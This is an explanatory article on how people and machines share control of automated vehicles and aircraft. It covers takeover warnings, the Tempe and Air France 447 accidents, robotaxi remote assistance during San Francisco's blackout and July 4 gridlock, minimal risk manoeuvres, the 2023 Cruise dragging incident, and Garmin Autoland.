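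Other carmakers are still pursuing Level 3 systems. Ford and General Motors plan to introduce theirs in 2028. GM will start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, and pickups and other SUVs should follow at an unspecified date (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen received a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

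For now, Mercedes and BMW have gone back to Level 2, where the driver must supervise at all times. BMW's replacement costs far less and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h if they keep watching the road (electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026)). This is a sensible commercial decision, but it requires drivers to do the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do, and at much higher speeds than BMW's Level 3 system, which let them read email.

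Mercedes's new system at least keeps the driver more involved. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes how drivers can help the car through awkward situations with small corrections. A driver who makes these corrections throughout a trip may keep better track of the traffic than one who waits for an alarm.

### The test driver in Tempe

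On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a test driver behind the wheel to watch it and intervene if needed.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't correctly predict her path. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

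The test driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer too late to make a difference. A driver watching the road would probably have had time to brake, although the darkness makes the margin hard to estimate.

The takeover failed at the first step. The car gave no useful alert, so the driver had to notice the danger unprompted after a long stretch in which the car had driven itself. The NTSB named her distraction as the main cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed footage from the camera facing the driver.

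Companies still use this arrangement to test automated cars. In March 2026, GM put 200 cars with its future Level 3 system on highways in California and Michigan, each with a test driver who could take control (Jalopnik's *GM Is Testing Eyes-Free Driving In Michigan And California* (2026)). Customers may eventually be free to look away from the road, but test drivers have to keep watching the system until it is proven reliable.

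### The crew of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots announced within seconds that he had the controls. But about four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

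In between, according to the 2012 report by the French accident investigator BEA, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed by about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Because the airspeed data was unreliable, the flight controls had also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall or made the required recovery, which begins with lowering the nose.

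The aircraft's stall warning made this harder. It stopped when the measured speed became extremely low, because the system treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot then lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to restart, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had little chance to reconstruct what had happened.

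A standard take-over measurement would have rated this crew as very fast, but they did not understand the situation, and the first inputs turned a temporary loss of airspeed data into a stall. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had described a similar problem 26 years before the crash, in which operators suddenly need a rarely practised skill under unusual conditions.

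One accident can't show how often this happens. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely.

### How much warnings, monitoring and training help

Longer warnings are the best-supported measure for cars. In a review cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, McDonald and colleagues found that drivers took only 0.27 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. On that basis, increasing the warning from 7 seconds to 10 would leave the driver about 2.2 more seconds to deal with the hazard. The relationship may not hold for much longer warnings, because most of the reviewed studies involved situations that were already critical.

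The difficulty is knowing early enough that the driver will have to take over. At 130 km/h, an 18-second warning has to come 650 metres ahead. A map can provide that much notice of a motorway exit, and a road authority might provide it for planned roadworks, but an onboard camera probably can't detect debris that far away. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

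Driver monitoring could prevent some of the slowest responses. The meta-analysis suggests that a camera that stopped drivers from holding a phone would save 0.6 to 1.3 seconds on average, or about 20 to 48 metres at 130 km/h. The benefit may be larger for drivers who have fallen asleep. UN Regulation 157 already requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond. In Tempe, an alarm that sounded whenever the driver looked down for too long might well have prevented the death. But a camera can't detect a mistaken belief. In the study by Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed reported that they had expected the car to brake.

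In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) study drivers' spare capacity and personal characteristics as predictors of how long they will take to resume control. If such predictions became reliable, a car could warn a busy or slow driver earlier than others. The predictions would also have to work for people who have used the system for months, since they may behave differently from study volunteers.

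Practice clearly speeds up takeovers in the short term. In experiments, the second takeover was about a second faster than the first, but it usually followed so soon that the result is weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts. Carmakers could ask buyers to rehearse a few takeovers at little cost, but few private drivers would probably keep practising the way airline pilots do in simulators.

Training is most valuable where stopping isn't an option, as in an aircraft. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise in a simulator. She recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The Air France crew probably needed both kinds of training. Pilots can rehearse the standard response to unreliable airspeed,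 but they also have to recognise the problem while several alarms distract them.

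## What can a remote operator do when a vehicle is stuck?

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, help usually comes from someone in an office who can see through its cameras. That person can answer a question or suggest a path, and at Tesla can also drive the car very slowly. This can work well when one car has an unusual problem, but it worked badly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut caused the same problem for a large part of Waymo's local fleet at once.

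### One request for advice

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give only information and advice, and most of the others gave similar answers. Waymo's letter has the most detail about what happens during a request. Suppose a parked van blocks one of its cars:

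1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. The car stays in control of itself while it waits.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path around the van.
4. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
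5. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo says this takes seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before an agent answers. One of its videos shows a car waiting to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Better software changes which problems cars need help with. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes. These are shares of an unknown total, so they don't show how much help the cars need. When advice doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

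The car's own check is the main protection against bad advice, but it doesn't catch everything. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can use its sensors to check that a suggested path is clear, but when it sends a question because its sensors couldn't settle the matter, it is much less able to check the answer.

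### Driving from an office

Unlike a car that has stopped to wait for advice, a remotely driven car keeps moving while camera images travel over the wireless network to the operator's screen, the operator reacts, and the steering and braking commands travel back. According to research cited by Markey's office, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, 4 metres at 30 mph and 9.4 metres at 70 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time.

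The camera view also matters more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant, because the driver has to judge distances and notice pedestrians on a screen, without feeling the car brake or slide. Futurism, summarising a report in Wired, lists network delay and incomplete awareness of the surroundings as risks of direct control. A remote assistant's view can also be narrow or out of date, but the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

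If the connection fails during remote assistance, the car's software is still driving. Waymo says its cars can continue to a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora says its trucks would pull off the freeway. During remote driving, the remote operator is the driver, so something on board has to take over immediately if the connection fails.

Tesla limits this risk by keeping the speed down. Its staff may take direct control only as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. The software also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a first responder.

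Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with figures that some companies later gave Markey's staff.

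| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | Answer on how often staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Confidential, though requests per mile have fallen |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Left the question out |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 ms | Not given |
| Aurora | No | Not given | "Varies" |
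| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Types of request, but no rate |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Confidential |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not given |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk and objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. The objection to the delay seems weak. The extra 100 milliseconds each way would matter a great deal to someone steering, but hardly at all to someone who takes several seconds to answer anyway, and the report notes that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The concern about licences is more reasonable, because these agents hold Philippine ones. Waymo trains them on local road rules, but the school bus case shows that a wrong answer can lead a car to break the law.

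All seven companies declined to say how often their staff help. Waymo said the figure would give competitors insight into its engineering, and May Mobility said the companies' numbers aren't comparable. Cummings, the engineer who argued that people are needed wherever uncertainty is likely, suspects the companies are withholding the figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Both motives are plausible, and companies could address the concern about competitors by giving the numbers to a regulator in confidence.

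Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on the average time agents spend helping per trip. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, for more than 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 paid trips a week. That is 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or about 106 seconds per trip. The true average must be lower, because agents also spend time waiting for requests. Waymo's cars therefore do nearly all of their driving without human advice, although these figures don't show how many trips would have failed without it.

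The letter also lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but those figures give a ratio of about one to 43. There are probably somewhat fewer cars on the road per operator, since some of the fleet is always charging or under repair.

When his office published the findings on 31 March, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation covering delay in remote assistance and the location and qualifications of the staff who provide it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

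### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

At some signals, however, the cars requested confirmation from a person before going through. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

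The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That figure may count stalls rather than separate cars. Waymo's whole fleet at the time was a little over 2,500 vehicles in five metropolitan areas, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

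SFCTA and CBS News both report the figure 63, but for different things. According to SFCTA, cars had to be retrieved manually at least 63 times, twice by first responders. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 as the number of reported cases in which a car stopped in an intersection to wait for human commands. The two sets of cases may well overlap, but neither figure covers every car that held up traffic.

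At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city also struggled to reach the company. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. CBS News reported that officials finally reached the company after the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called personally. Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

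The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the software can handle a dark signal. The failure rate is unknown, because Waymo hasn't said how many attempts ended in a long wait. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives also declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why the cars stopped

Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, had reached a similar view within two days, telling Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But management and software problems are hard to separate here, because the software determines when a car sends a request, and Waymo had not updated that rule as its fleet grew.

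CBS News gave another explanation, that mobile service failed along with the power and the cars lost contact with their base. This may be true of some cars, but a complete loss of service can't explain the backlog of requests, since a disconnected car can't send one. According to the same report, most cars pulled over and parked, which is what Waymo says its cars do when they lose the connection.

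Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed regulators. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but that the rules required them to have a connection. He didn't identify the rule in that interview, and a connection requirement alone wouldn't explain why a car stopped in an intersection rather than at the kerb.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, most of which the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote before Waymo published its account, raises further possibilities. The agents may have answered, and the cars may have rejected every suggestion. A company may also handle its queue badly, so that delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. For example, some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth one first achieves nothing until somebody frees the car in front.

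The backlog is the best-supported explanation, because Waymo admitted it even though doing so hurt its reputation, and repeated it under questioning. Only Waymo has the records that would show how many cars had also lost their connection or rejected advice.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo hasn't published its request rate or how long an agent spends on each request, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Take 3,000 vehicles, 70 operators and requests that each occupy an operator for one minute. The average number of busy operators is

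$$\frac{\text{vehicles} \times \text{requests per vehicle per hour} \times \text{minutes per request}}{60}$$

At one request per vehicle per hour, this comes to an average of 50 operators. If the requests are independent, the number needed at any moment will usually be within about 14 of that average and will exceed 70 less than 1% of the time. A staff of 70 could therefore answer almost every car immediately.

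At two requests per vehicle per hour, the fleet needs 100 operators. The 70 on duty can answer 4,200 requests an hour, but 6,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After an hour, a new request would wait about 26 minutes.

In practice, a waiting car probably sends no new requests, so the backlog grows more slowly and levels off when 2,100 cars are still driving. Those cars send two requests an hour each, which adds up to the 4,200 an hour that the operators can answer. The other 900 cars, 30% of the fleet, are stuck at any given moment, for about 13 minutes each time, whereas there was almost no waiting before the request rate doubled.

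An event in a single city can cause this. If 600 cars in a blackout each sent a request every five minutes, they alone would need 120 operators, while cars in every other city relied on the same pool.

One operator can serve dozens of cars only because the cars normally need help at different times. In a blackout, every car in the area reaches dark traffic signals within the same few minutes, so their requests are no longer spread out. The blackout can also weaken the mobile network that carries those requests. Waymo's four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, protect it well if one of them loses power, but they don't help much when the cars cause a surge in requests. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge also slowed the hotline, so the city's dispatchers had trouble reporting blocked streets when there were the most to report.

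A company can respond by hiring more operators, programming its cars to send fewer requests, or taking cars off the road before the queue grows. Hiring enough operators for the worst day is expensive because most of the extra staff would have little to do on other days. Waymo mainly reduced requests, through an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to triage urgent problems, but it wouldn't tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available taxis when necessary. This is a sensible precaution, but cars already in dark intersections would still need to get out.

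Cummings wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman thinks regulators should demand proof that a company could cope with an earthquake. Both say companies should need further permits as their fleets grow. Permits based on fleet size make sense because a rule that is harmless with 300 cars can create a queue that overwhelms the remote staff in a fleet of 3,000.

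### The Fourth of July gridlock

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Waymo's cars got stuck again, mainly around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that around a dozen cars were affected. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) counted more than 30 in the show's only parking area, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens stranded.

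Some cars were stopped for so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks then couldn't reach them through the traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. City shuttle buses were also stuck in the traffic.

The cause appears to have been different from December's, when many cars could have moved if somebody had answered their requests. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures in its statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*), and none of these reports mentions a backlog of requests or a lost connection. A prompt answer might not have helped the cars in the Presidio, because there was often nowhere to go. Waymo has not published a full account, so slow responses may still have contributed.

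It is also unclear how much of the jam was Waymo's fault. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a letter in which Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for several key obstructions, but the article also points to the large number of cars. Human drivers sat in the same traffic for hours, but they can squeeze onto the verge or follow a police officer's hand signals, and they won't leave an empty car in the lane with a flat battery.

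Both events showed the same weakness in how the company recovers its cars. The fleet also shares tow trucks and roadside crews as a fallback, and the same traffic that trapped the cars kept the crews away. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that a single confused Waymo at the head of a queue can turn all the cars behind it into "paperweights".

Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they can handle large events, keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and share live data with the city. In his letter, he also mentioned reports that manual overrides for public safety staff hadn't worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). By the end of July, there was also a federal proposal for standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F.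 Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

Keeping the cars away from big events would be simpler, and Smith accepts that as a short-term measure in some situations. He doesn't think it can be permanent, because a hospital technician may need a ride to work on the night of the fireworks. His objection will be stronger if people come to depend on these services.

### Where to allow remote driving

Some companies and researchers see remote driving as a way to extend an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), for example by having a remote driver steer it through a construction site. Brettin and colleagues consider what happens if the connection fails halfway through. The remote driver can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated system may not be able to stop it safely because it wasn't designed for that environment. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs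 into it.

Operators currently choose where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for a safety case, because nobody can guarantee a mobile connection. It depends on masts that the vehicle's maker doesn't control and on how many other people are using them. A second network helps, but a blackout or a crowd of 100,000 people could disrupt both.

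One proposal would let a remote driver take the vehicle only where an on-board system could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection failed at that moment. This system would be dedicated to that task, whereas ISO 23793-1, a standard on such manoeuvres, makes them a function of the automated driving system itself.

The proposal can let a vehicle operate in more places because stopping safely is often easier than continuing. A system that can't interpret a road worker's hand signals might still be able to find a clear space and pull into it, and a remote driver may then take the vehicle through the site. If the lane is so narrow that any stop would endanger workers or following traffic, the vehicle has to stay out of the site, even if its connection to the remote driver is strong.

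When a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection, braking in a straight line is usually not enough. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated this happening on an urban road, with the vehicle braking in its lane and another car behind it. They varied how hard the vehicle braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be considered unsafe under their assumptions. Other researchers have proposed that a remote driver always keep a clear corridor ahead long enough to stop in, but this protects against hitting something in front and does little to prevent a collision from behind.

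Germany already requires remotely driven vehicles to have a minimal risk function and a defined operating area that takes network coverage into account. According to Brettin and colleagues, the regulation doesn't specify in detail how that function must work. Their own rule would be stricter and would restrict the business of companies like Vay, where one of the four researchers works.

The rule would have done little about the backlog in San Francisco, where there were too few people to answer. Under the rule, each vehicle is also assessed separately. If a mobile mast fails, every remotely driven vehicle that depends on it has to stop at about the same time, and a stop that is safe for one van may not be safe when twenty vans stop on the same street.

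## Can the machine bring itself to safety without a person?

If a remote driver loses the connection, or a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the machine has to get to safety by itself. Metro trains do this well because a stopped train is nearly always safe. A stopped car may not be safe, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Even so, an automatic system landed an aircraft in a real emergency in December 2025.

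### Machines that can stop and machines that can't

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault puts it into a safe state, usually by switching something off. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while, because switching it off would be dangerous.

Metro trains are mostly fail-safe. The emergency brake typically stays off only while a circuit carries current, so a broken wire or a power failure stops the train. Stopping from 80 km/h takes roughly 17 seconds. The signalling then keeps other trains away until staff arrive. The motor controller on the Yokohama train was an exception, because it kept its last direction when the wire lost current. If a train catches fire, operators generally want it to carry on to the next station, where passengers can get out, so even a metro train needs some ability to keep going.

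A car travelling at 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop if it brakes at a controlled 4 metres per second squared. It has to steer the whole way, so its steering and some of its sensors have to keep working after the fault. Once it has stopped, nothing keeps other drivers out of its lane. Kröger and Brettin write that a stop in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and that the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. If there is no shoulder, the car may have to drive several kilometres to an exit.

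An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state immediately. It must keep flying, find an airport and land, and every system it needs to do so must keep working until it has landed. When the automatic landing system in the Colorado case announced its plans, the aircraft was still 19 minutes from the runway.

### How a car brings itself to a stop

A car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre when it detects a reason for one. Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 such reasons into three groups. In the first, something goes wrong while the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), such as a power failure, a lost radio connection, a flood or violent interference by a passenger. In the second, the car reaches or crosses the edge of its ODD. The third covers whatever the designers didn't allow for, including combinations of events nobody imagined.

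A car can detect a failing power supply by measuring the voltage. Reasons in the third group are much harder to detect, because nobody has written a test for them. The car may detect only a symptom, such as wheels that turn at different speeds.

Next, the car has to work out what it can still do. In a filing to California regulators, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company then majority-owned by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they leave, on a scale of five "degraded states".

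| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs a service | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, but the car can still drive and handle a further fault | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
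| 4 | Part of the main driving system, so the backup takes over | Slows gradually while steering out of places such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The more function a car has lost, the sooner it has to stop and the less choice it has about where, so more serious faults tend to leave it stopped in worse places.

A car that can still choose where to stop must pick a place it can reach. ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, distinguishes between stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder. The shoulder is usually better, but a car may have to cross another lane to get there. If the sensors on that side have failed, it may be safer for the car to stop in its lane.

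The car keeps steering and monitoring the road while it brakes. It switches on its hazard lights, ideally before it has slowed much, so that drivers behind have time to react. Once it has stopped, it alerts remote staff. In Cruise's states 3 to 5, a field team then collects the car.

### Spare brakes, steering, power and sensors

If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the front wheels with more effort. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its builders typically add a second brake controller, a steering motor with two separately powered halves, and a second battery. The car also needs enough working sensors to see where it is going after a fault, and a second computer that can at least control the stop.

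Duplicate parts help much less if one event can disable both. Suppose each of two brake controllers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in 100 million. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both controllers, such as water or a software bug, both fail on about 1 trip in a million, 100 times as often. Kröger and Brettin recommend diversity for this reason. Their example is the nuclear industry, where extra copies of a safety system have not been enough to make failure extremely unlikely. A plant there might need emergency diesel generators of different designs.

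A narrower ODD can reduce how much of this equipment a car needs. At 30 km/h, a shuttle braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, so a short-range backup sensor can cover the whole distance. At 130 km/h, the same braking takes about 163 metres, so the backup sensor has to work at that distance or more.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, turn this idea into a design method. For each driving condition and each fault, the designer decides whether the car must drive on afterwards or only stop, and then works out which abilities it must keep. The car's remaining ability is that of its weakest essential system,

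$$\Phi = \min_{l} \varphi_l$$

where $\varphi_l$ is the performance that remains in system $l$, such as sensing, computing or power, as a share of the original. A spare lidar is no help to a car that can't steer. A second test checks each direction separately, because a car can keep most of its sensors and still be blind on the side where it needs to pull over.

In a test of the method on an invented car, removing parts offered few safe savings. Moving sensors or combining functions did better, and the best design cut the modelled cost by 5.55%. The inputs were made up, so this figure isn't an estimate for any real vehicle. The more useful point is that, before counting spare parts, the designer has to choose whether the car should drive on or stop. Equipment that only has to stop the car can be simpler, but a company that chooses it will have more stranded cars and need more people to deal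 with them.

### What happens after the stop

Regulators have paid much more attention to the stop than to what follows it. In the EU, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition once self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car from the road if the cause remains. They found the same gap for partial failures, such as when a car has lost its backup power supply but can still drive. The EU leaves the procedures to the manufacturer's operating manual. Swiss law is more specific and allows only a driver on the spot to move the car away if the automated system can't.

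Kröger and Brettin also read ISO 23793-1:2024 as requiring a person to interact with the system every time a vehicle resumes operation. This appears stricter than the EU regulation, whose wording allows a self-check to be enough. Under the standard, a car that stopped for fog would need a person to get involved before it set off again, even if the fog had cleared and its self-check was completely reliable.

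That person can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place. There is a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, but the connection might drop halfway, the faulty car might swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. On the hard shoulder, leaving the car alone may be the best choice even if it has fully recovered, because it would have to rejoin traffic at motorway speed. Moving the car is less risky on city streets because the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.

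The operator has to make this decision mainly with information from the car, including data from the sensors that may have caused the stop. In some cases, both staying and moving may be unacceptably risky.

Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their reasons in two brainstorming sessions with no more than eight participants. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for, which raises the question of whether someone needs to monitor these cars continuously. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system.

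They conclude that outside help is indispensable, at least while automated cars are new. They call this paradoxical, since engineers developed the technology partly to remove human error. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak, because the trees cover only a small part of the list and have no probabilities on their branches. The trees can show that a car might get stuck in a certain way, but not how often.

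Still, the conclusion seems right for physical tasks. A car with a dead battery has to be towed, however good its software is, and driverless metros still send staff out to stopped trains after decades of operation. The conclusion is less convincing for the decision to restart. Kröger and Brettin themselves think a better system could check its own health and plan its return to traffic, although this would be expensive and some uncertainty would remain.

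They also propose shrinking the ODD to places where the car can stop acceptably. A car able to drive through a long tunnel without a hard shoulder would still have to take another route unless it could always reach the far end after a fault. Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to remote driving. The rule would make the minimal risk manoeuvre much more dependable, but it could exclude many useful roads. Kröger and Brettin consider only private cars, and they note that a fleet might not find enough room on the shoulder if several cars had to stop at once. The blackout in San Francisco caused a similar problem at intersections.

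### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco injured a woman while it was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and later made public. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the report's separate timelines into one. The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. Counting from the moment the robotaxi hit her, the sequence was:

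1. At −2.9 seconds, a Nissan with a human driver struck her at 21.7 mph without braking.
2. At −0.78 seconds, she landed in front of the robotaxi, about 21.5 feet ahead. The robotaxi had no passengers.
3. At 0 seconds, the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then ran over her. Its software recorded a side impact.
4. At 1.78 seconds, it came to a stop with her underneath.
5. At 1.83 seconds, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
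6. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault response, and it came to rest 3 seconds later.

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, while Koopman, working from the same analysis, argues that it could have if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The robotaxi's second movement, after the impact, is much less disputed. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

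The car made that movement because its software had recorded a side impact. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. A side collision called for a milder response, an "outermost lane stop" away from traffic. The software located the impact using its tracking data from just before the collision. At that moment, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

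A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but the map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no program that had crashed or malfunctioned, so a spare brake or computer would have made no difference. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging, but the software never identified them as a person's. The wheel-speed check that ended the dragging detected only that the car was moving abnormally. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet without that check.

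Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so promptly because the company had been criticized for stalled robotaxis that blocked traffic. He also argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

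On a city street with a 25 mph limit, this rule does little harm, because other drivers wait only a minute or two while someone looks through the cameras. The rule is harder to apply on a motorway, where waiting could leave an injured person and a stationary car in front of traffic moving at 70 mph. But the case for waiting is strongest where pedestrians are common, and they are rare on motorways.

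Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with an update, the car would have remained stationary. Cruise estimated that the problem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That risk is negligible for a single car, but a fleet that drove the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's crash study would expect between 0.6 and 6 such collisions. A company can therefore drive millions of miles, as Cruise had with about five million, without encountering the case in which an automatic manoeuvre does harm.

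### The aircraft that landed itself

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells an emergency system called Autoland that takes over from the pilot. A pilot or passenger can start it with a red button, and it starts itself if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or an unresponsive pilot. The Epic E1000 AX has several activation buttons throughout its cabin, as Ryan reports in *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (2026). Once active, Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, informs air traffic control and lands.

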